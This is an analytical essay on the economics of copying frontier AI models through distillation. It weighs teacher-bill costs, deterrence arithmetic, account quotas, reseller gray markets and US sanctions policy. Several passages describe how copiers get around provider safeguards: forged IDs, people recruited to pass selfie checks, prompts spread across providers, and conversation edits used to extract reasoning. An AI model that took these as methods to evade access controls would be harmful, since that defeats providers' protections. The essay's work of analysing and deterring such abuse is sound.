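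The grading raised the student's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, from 24.2 to 65.0, compared with the teacher's 80.8. On GPQA Diamond, which tests science, the student's score rose only from 35.7 to 36.5, while the teacher scored 78.7.

Even the gain in mathematics is less than it seems, because Hong and colleagues measured it with the student's reasoning mode switched off. With reasoning on, the student scored 70.4 on AIME before training and 75.4 after training with the same method. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from teaching the student to solve problems without its reasoning mode that it could already solve with it.

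The study does show that scoring can work much better than imitation. In a separate comparison with an open teacher, fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions raised the AIME score to only 26.7, while the grading method reached 63.3. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a smaller difference for long tasks, where a student consults a stronger model and then learns to manage alone. Training on scores of the student's own attempts reached 59.8, compared with 55.4 for imitating the consulted answers and 52.1 for learning only from the student's unaided successes. Lambert is right that the student has to generate its own attempts, but a teacher can make those attempts more useful.

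Hong and colleagues estimated the API cost at about $1,500 but did not say which teacher's prices they used. A full pass through their 17,000 problems, with eight attempts at each, would take about 136,000 gradings. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were therefore enough for a complete experiment on a small model.

Doing this for a large model costs more. Lambert replied to Thompson that model graders are unreliable in reinforcement learning and that no Chinese lab could afford to use the strongest ones throughout a run. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts. If a grader read 10,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each attempt, using Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 8.8 cents per attempt, or about $466,000 in total. That is more than twice the $202,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero's computing. Using one of the cheapest Claude or GPT models would cost about $5,800.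 Whether a lab can afford to use a teacher as a grader therefore depends on whether a cheap one is good enough, which is least likely for the difficult tasks that CNAS has in mind.

### Teacher bills and the cost of independent development

Anthropic wrote in February that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. Companies seldom disclose what independent development costs, but Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

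The table divides that figure, taken as $30 million for Claude, by the low and high estimates of MiniMax's teacher bill. It then adds DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 to the bill as a stand-in for the cost of MiniMax's base model, which is not public.

| What the copier's cost includes | Copier's cost | $30 million divided by that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low teacher bill | $0.65 million | 46 |
| Low teacher bill and base model | $6.2 million | 4.8 |
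| High teacher bill | $8.1 million | 3.7 |
| High teacher bill and base model | $13.7 million | 2.2 |

With the low bill, leaving out the base model makes copying look almost ten times cheaper than it otherwise would.

Even the lower ratios overstate copying's cost advantage, because the $30 million paid for the whole of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while MiniMax bought only answers about coding and tools. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) describes a distilled model as a "lossy projection" of its teacher. A student can match the teacher on the test its developer cares about but lose abilities that nobody thought to test. The White House similarly said in an April 2026 memo that copies made through unauthorised campaigns don't match the original's full performance.

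Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. But if a student outperforms its teacher at something, the difference has to come from other training, which the teacher bill doesn't include either.

Training costs also leave out most of the research on both sides. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their computing for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* compares R1's "reported training cost of roughly $6 million" with American laboratories' investments, so it measures the cost of final training runs against entire budgets.

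A fairer calculation starts with what the same company would have spent to get the same ability without the teacher:

saving = cost without the teacher − (teacher bill + remaining cost with the teacher)

For example, suppose a lab has spent $5.6 million on a base model and needs another $10 million to turn it into a good coding agent. If it buys $1 million of Claude's answers, it needs to spend only $5 million more. Copying saves $4 million, or about a quarter of the total. Dividing $10 million by $1 million would suggest that copying was ten times cheaper, but that leaves out the $5 million the lab still has to spend. These numbers are invented, because no Chinese lab has published what it would have spent without a teacher.

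Human work is probably the most direct substitute for a teacher model's answers. Beren notes that American labs pay data companies billions of dollars for experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that China has plenty of people who could do the same. Chinese labs prefer to use models because models are far cheaper and easier to manage. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) cost 8 cents, which is less than any expert would charge to write a worked solution of that length.

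Money may also be the wrong measure of cost for a company that can't get enough chips. Interconnects describes API access as one of the few ways such a company can buy more computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they could reuse without querying o1 again.

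## Which costs could deter a copier

Copying pays as long as the benefit is greater than everything the copier expects to pay for it:

B > T + A + p × S

B is the money the copier saves elsewhere in development by using a teacher's answers. T is the teacher bill, and A is the cost of access, including accounts, false identities and replacements for accounts the provider closes. The last term is the expected penalty, which is the probability p of punishment times its size S.

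Suppose, for illustration, that copying saves a company $50 million and the teacher bill is $5 million. If access costs nothing and nobody punishes the company, it gains $45 million. Any one of these changes would cancel the gain:

| Term | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Price of answers | Ten times higher |
| Cost of access | $45 million |
| Benefit of the answers | 90% lower |
| Expected penalty | $45 million, such as a 10% chance of losing $450 million |

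Smaller changes can together eliminate the gain from copying. If the benefit fell by half and prices doubled, the company would still gain $15 million, but a 5% chance of a $300 million penalty would cancel that gain.

### A tenfold price rise for everyone

To charge copiers ten times as much, a provider would first have to identify them, and then it could close their accounts instead. If it can't identify them, it would have to raise prices for every customer. Claude Fable 5.2 would go from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens to $80 and $400. Ordinary customers would probably switch to a competitor, and so could the copier. Prices have been falling, with Fable 5.2 costing a fifth less than its predecessor.

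Resellers make it harder to deter copiers by raising prices. A copier who buys access from a reseller at 20% of list price pays $1 million instead of $5 million, so the list price would have to rise fiftyfold to bring the bill to $50 million. Higher API prices might not affect resellers who divide up flat-rate subscriptions.

Even a smaller rise, such as a doubling of the price, would lead a copier who chooses requests carefully to drop the least useful ones, because those answers would cost more than they are worth. The gains from extra tokens tend to flatten out, so the copier might lose very little.

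High prices would deter academic researchers long before they deterred Alibaba. All 59,029 of s1's traces would cost up to $8,500 at current prices and up to $85,000 after a tenfold rise, which few university groups could pay.

### Twenty-six exchanges a day

A provider can also limit the number of exchanges per account. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June made 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June.

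28.8 million ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A limit of 100 a day would not affect an account with average use. The whole campaign came to 640,000 exchanges a day, and its operators could have fitted them into far fewer accounts:

| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|
| 25 | 25,600 |
| 100 | 6,400 |
| 1,000 | 640 |

A limit low enough to affect the average account would severely restrict ordinary customers. The coding session described earlier took 20 exchanges, so a programmer limited to 25 a day could finish only one such session a day.

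The average of 26 exchanges a day assumes that every account stayed open for all 45 days. Anthropic may have closed accounts throughout the campaign while the operators opened new ones. If each account lasted nine days, about 5,000 were open at a time, with 128 exchanges a day each. A daily limit of 100 exchanges per account would then have restricted the operators, but they could have got around it by keeping 6,400 accounts open at a time, which would have taken 32,000 accounts over the whole campaign.

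Quotas work much better against a copier with one account. At 100 exchanges a day, collecting all of s1's traces would take 590 days, and the project's roughly 150,000 requests would take more than four years. The thousand traces that the researchers kept would take only ten days, so the limit would barely slow a copier who reused their published questions.

Parameter extraction also takes many queries. Since the API changes of 2024, recovering a layer the size of ada's would take about 190 million. At 100 queries a day each, one account would need more than 5,000 years to send them, but 25,000 accounts would need 76 days.

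### The cost of an account

Identity checks and account closures raise the cost of access in a simple way:

access cost per exchange = cost of an account ÷ exchanges before the provider closes it

The accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged 1,152 exchanges each. Verified Claude accounts have no public price, but Qian describes a comparable black market that arose from Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their eyes. Iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold there for under $30. At $30 per account, access would have cost Alibaba's operators $750,000 in total, or 2.6 cents per exchange. An agent's exchange costs slightly more, 2.9 cents, at list price with caching.

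Closing accounts sooner would raise the cost a great deal. If Anthropic had closed each account after 100 exchanges, access would have cost 30 cents per exchange, or $8.6 million in total, and the operators would have needed 288,000 identities. Slowing each account down is much less effective than detecting it early.

Anthropic has made accounts harder to get. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, sellers responded with forged documents, faked faces and agents who travel to poorer countries to recruit people to pass the check in person. Different people supply the accounts, phone numbers, payments and proxy servers, so when Anthropic closes one operation, the rest of the supply chain survives and a replacement can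 be running within hours.

Resale prices suggest that these measures have not made access expensive. Resellers typically charged about 10% of list price when Qian wrote in May, a month after the selfie checks began. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column on the same market, gave the same figure in October. Anthropic had meanwhile closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a history of Claude bans.

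Resellers seem to treat account closures as a routine business expense. One reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating costs, according to CNAS. The trade is also fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary Beijing office building where, by one occupant's count, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models.

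Even if resellers' prices hold steady, their costs may have risen, because they could make up the difference by substituting cheaper models more often or selling more of their customers' conversations.

A US export control on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the only measure that probably stopped Chinese access. Uren thinks it worked because it also kept almost everyone else from using the models. The government lifted the control at the end of June.

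A provider also loses revenue when it closes accounts. According to 袁, Anthropic's share prospectus says that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers later found to have broken its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, so copiers may account for little of it. CNAS argues that helping a competitor costs a developer more than it earns from a copier's fees. That is plausible for a known copier, but it is a weaker reason to turn away a large customer who is only suspected of copying.

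### Pooled detection

A copier who spreads requests over several companies shows each one only part of the campaign. For example, a copier can query an OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts or answers with the model's developer, so the developer may learn very little about how those customers use the model. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many providers, can also hide the customer's identity.

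CNAS proposes that the companies share warning signs quickly through an industry forum. Each company would convert suspicious prompts into hashes, short codes that can be compared without revealing the text, and add them to a common database. Technology companies already do this with terrorist material. Resellers can change the name, payment card and network address behind a request, but the prompt still has to reach the model, so a match between two companies' databases would suggest a campaign. A copier could reword the prompts at little cost to avoid a match, although CNAS wants the system to detect similar prompts as well as identical ones.

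OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum in April, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member when CNAS wrote in June. Companies were unsure how much they could share under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify the rules, and the National Security Agency to tell companies who is behind the accounts.

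If shared warnings let a provider close an account after 100 exchanges instead of 1,000, access would cost ten times as much. But shared warnings can't stop a lab from buying conversations that a reseller's ordinary customers have already had. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this route much harder to block than direct copying.

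### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

In October, Anthropic introduced several new safeguards. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one, "preserved thinking", which restricts customers' ability to edit the earlier part of a conversation. Such edits had been a way to extract reasoning.

The first sign that such measures were working came in late November. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. A source familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

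The sources are anonymous, and GLM-5.5 would probably have been difficult to finish anyway. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released that week. Still, this is better evidence than reseller prices that the labs themselves now find access harder to get. An individual programmer can tolerate an unreliable account, but a lab needs millions of consistent answers. A delay also hurts a lab because a new model may lead the market for only a few months.

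Moonshot responded by switching to Google and Meta models for distillation because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to Constantin's (2026) account of the same Reuters report, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. When one company adds a safeguard, the copier therefore loses only the difference between that company's model and the best one still available. If Google's model is nearly as good a teacher, the difference is small. The safeguard has a much larger effect if every leading company adopts it, or if the protected model has an ability that no other model has.

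### Making the answers less useful

A provider can also leave a suspected copier's account open but reduce what the copier gains from it. Hiding reasoning traces already does this to some extent. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend also subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, to make them less useful as training data.

In the $50 million example, this alone would deter the copier only if it destroyed 90% of the benefit. Milder changes seem to have a much smaller effect. The rewritten traces that Ding and colleagues tested removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the student's gain on AIME. Outright errors may not do much harm either, since s1 improved a great deal even though nearly half of its training solutions were wrong.

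Altered grades might do more damage than altered solutions. If a copier uses the teacher as a grader, as DeepSeek did with Claude, grades that sometimes favoured the worse answer would push the student towards worse answers. No one has published a test of this defence.

Altering some answers could also affect the rest, because a copier who knows that some are unreliable has to check all of them, or pay for the same answer from several accounts and compare. The agencies say that Chinese companies already have sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Checking costs money, and it is hardest when the copier most needs a teacher, because the copier's own model can't judge the answer.

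The main objection to altering answers is that it can harm customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a copier, and a detector catches 90% of those requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 from copiers and 999 from everyone else. More than half of the altered answers would go to ordinary customers, and might put faulty code or wrong calculations into their work.

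The share of requests that come from copiers and the detector's accuracy are assumptions, but mistakes do happen. According to 袁, customers appealed 398,000 of Anthropic's account closures in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them. One user in mainland China, where Claude isn't available, had expected to be banned for their location but was banned because the system judged them to be under 18.

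The 42,000 reversals are about 10% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the closures. The number of mistaken closures is probably higher, since some people must have opened a new account instead of appealing. Customers whose accounts are closed at least know that something has happened, whereas someone who gets a subtly worse answer has no reason to appeal, and the provider has no easy way to discover the mistake.

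If a provider altered every answer it sent through a suspected reseller, most of the people affected might be students and programmers who have nothing to do with distillation. They would have broken the provider's rules on access, but bad answers could still hurt them and anyone who relied on their work.

### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

Until 2026, a company caught copying could expect to lose some accounts and little else. Soon after Anthropic's February disclosures, Wildeford and Bearman argued in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that the expected cost had been "trivial relative to the value extracted". Just Security similarly described a high expected benefit and a "near-zero expected cost". The penalty was surely small, but the value is much less certain. Wildeford and Bearman themselves call the amount of ability transferred "unclear and disputed".

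The White House responded on 23 April with NSTM-4, a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In it, the administration promised to share information with American companies, help them develop good practices and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable, but it did not impose a penalty. Uren mocked the promise to explore measures as a commitment to nothing. According to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University, the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and to name DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

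The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. The bill would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and keep a public list of those responsible. Officials would also have to decide formally whether to put each company on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist whose members need a licence to receive controlled American goods. The president would be authorised to freeze companies' assets. The bill had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it.

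何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports critics' concerns that the bill's definition of a model extraction attack depends too heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect change what the government punishes. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list, because it might otherwise rely on AI companies' accusations against their competitors. This demand is reasonable, because outsiders can't check any of the counts Anthropic has published so far.

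Another House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill could raise the cost of access, but *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes no penalty for copiers. One of its sponsors, Representative Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that China can copy American models for "5 to 10% of the spend". That looks low, since MiniMax's estimated API bill plus the cost of a base model came to between 21% and 46% of what Anthropic spent training Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

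Public accusations and threats had no visible effect in the following months. The Alibaba campaign began on the day the committee approved H.R. 8283 and continued for six weeks. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February and more than 23 million by September, according to Constantin. Part of that increase may reflect better detection or a longer period.

### Sanctions and their limits

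Wildeford and Bearman would put the companies on the Entity List. They would also use the 2022 Protecting American Intellectual Property Act against the companies and the resellers that help them. The law covers significant theft of trade secrets, and the government first used it in February 2026. It is unclear whether answers that a provider sells to its customers can be trade secrets, so Just Security proposes starting with national security powers instead.

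CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency and act in stages. The government would first freeze the assets of resellers and forbid American companies to sell AI services to the Chinese labs. It would freeze the labs' own assets only if they kept copying. The stages are meant to leave each company with something to lose.

A penalty deters a company only if the company can avoid it by behaving differently. The Commerce Department put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping China's military, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 the company had nevertheless distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Because Z.AI is already on the list, listing it again for distillation would change nothing.

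The Entity List may still allow American providers to sell API answers to listed companies, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat those answers as controlled goods. CNAS wants Congress to close this gap with another bill, the Remote Access Security Act. Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries, and some have done so within weeks, according to Just Security.

The penalty would vary greatly between companies. Anthropic noted in its June letter that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States. Losing access to American banks and investors could cost Alibaba far more than it saves on training data. If the loss were $10 billion, even a 1% chance of it would add $100 million to the expected cost of copying. A smaller lab with few American investors or customers has much less to lose.

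The government has been reluctant to use these powers. Reuters reported in June that the government had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List but held back to avoid increasing tensions with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July. By mid-October the government had not listed any company for distillation, according to Zhou. It added seven companies in November, including an Alibaba subsidiary, but the reason was the risk that they would divert AI chips, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List*.

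| US measure | What it could change | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Access, through shared information | Issued 23 April 2026, without penalties |
| H.R. 8283 | Penalties | Approved in committee 22 April, not law by 15 November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Access, through voluntary standards | Proposed in October |
| Entity List, for distillation | Penalties | No company listed by mid-October |
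| Financial sanctions | Penalties | Threatened in July |

One reason for this reluctance is that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that the United States needs but has little capacity to refine. Just Security accepts this risk but argues that clear conditions for lifting each sanction would reduce it. Uren expects the risk to deter the United States, and doubts that Washington has enough leverage over China's AI industry. If Chinese companies expect the same, they will act as though p were close to zero, however severe the threatened sanctions are.

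In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes punishing only industrial-scale fraud. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three large American companies while harming other developers. Fedasiuk expects effective measures to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

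Fudan University regards the whole effort as an attempt to exclude competitors in the name of security. But it accepts that American restrictions could make the late stages of training more expensive and good synthetic data scarcer in the short term. It expects Chinese developers to respond by doing more research of their own.

### Restricting chips instead

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that fully preventing distillation seemed "almost impossible" when copiers can spread their access widely. He thought restricting chip sales would have far more effect, because shipping and installing tens of thousands of smuggled chips is much harder than getting access to a banned model. A provider could offer its best models only in its own products, without an API, but Lambert doubted that any leading company would give up its API business.

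Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, but the US government has since restricted this. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to ship American chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

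The threshold would not stop a project like s1, which trained on 16 H100s in under half an hour. It matters for large models, where most of the work comes after the copier has bought the answers. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to The Business Times. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Z.AI may be less exposed because it has partly opened its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, though the rule could still delay GLM-5.5 until 2027.

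Chip restrictions slow the copier down, but they don't necessarily make copying less attractive. A company can use bought answers in place of scarce computing power, so the restrictions may raise B for a company that still has enough chips to train on the answers, and lower it only for one that doesn't. Moonshot is trying to keep enough computing power for this training. Constantin reports that it is looking to rent some in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.
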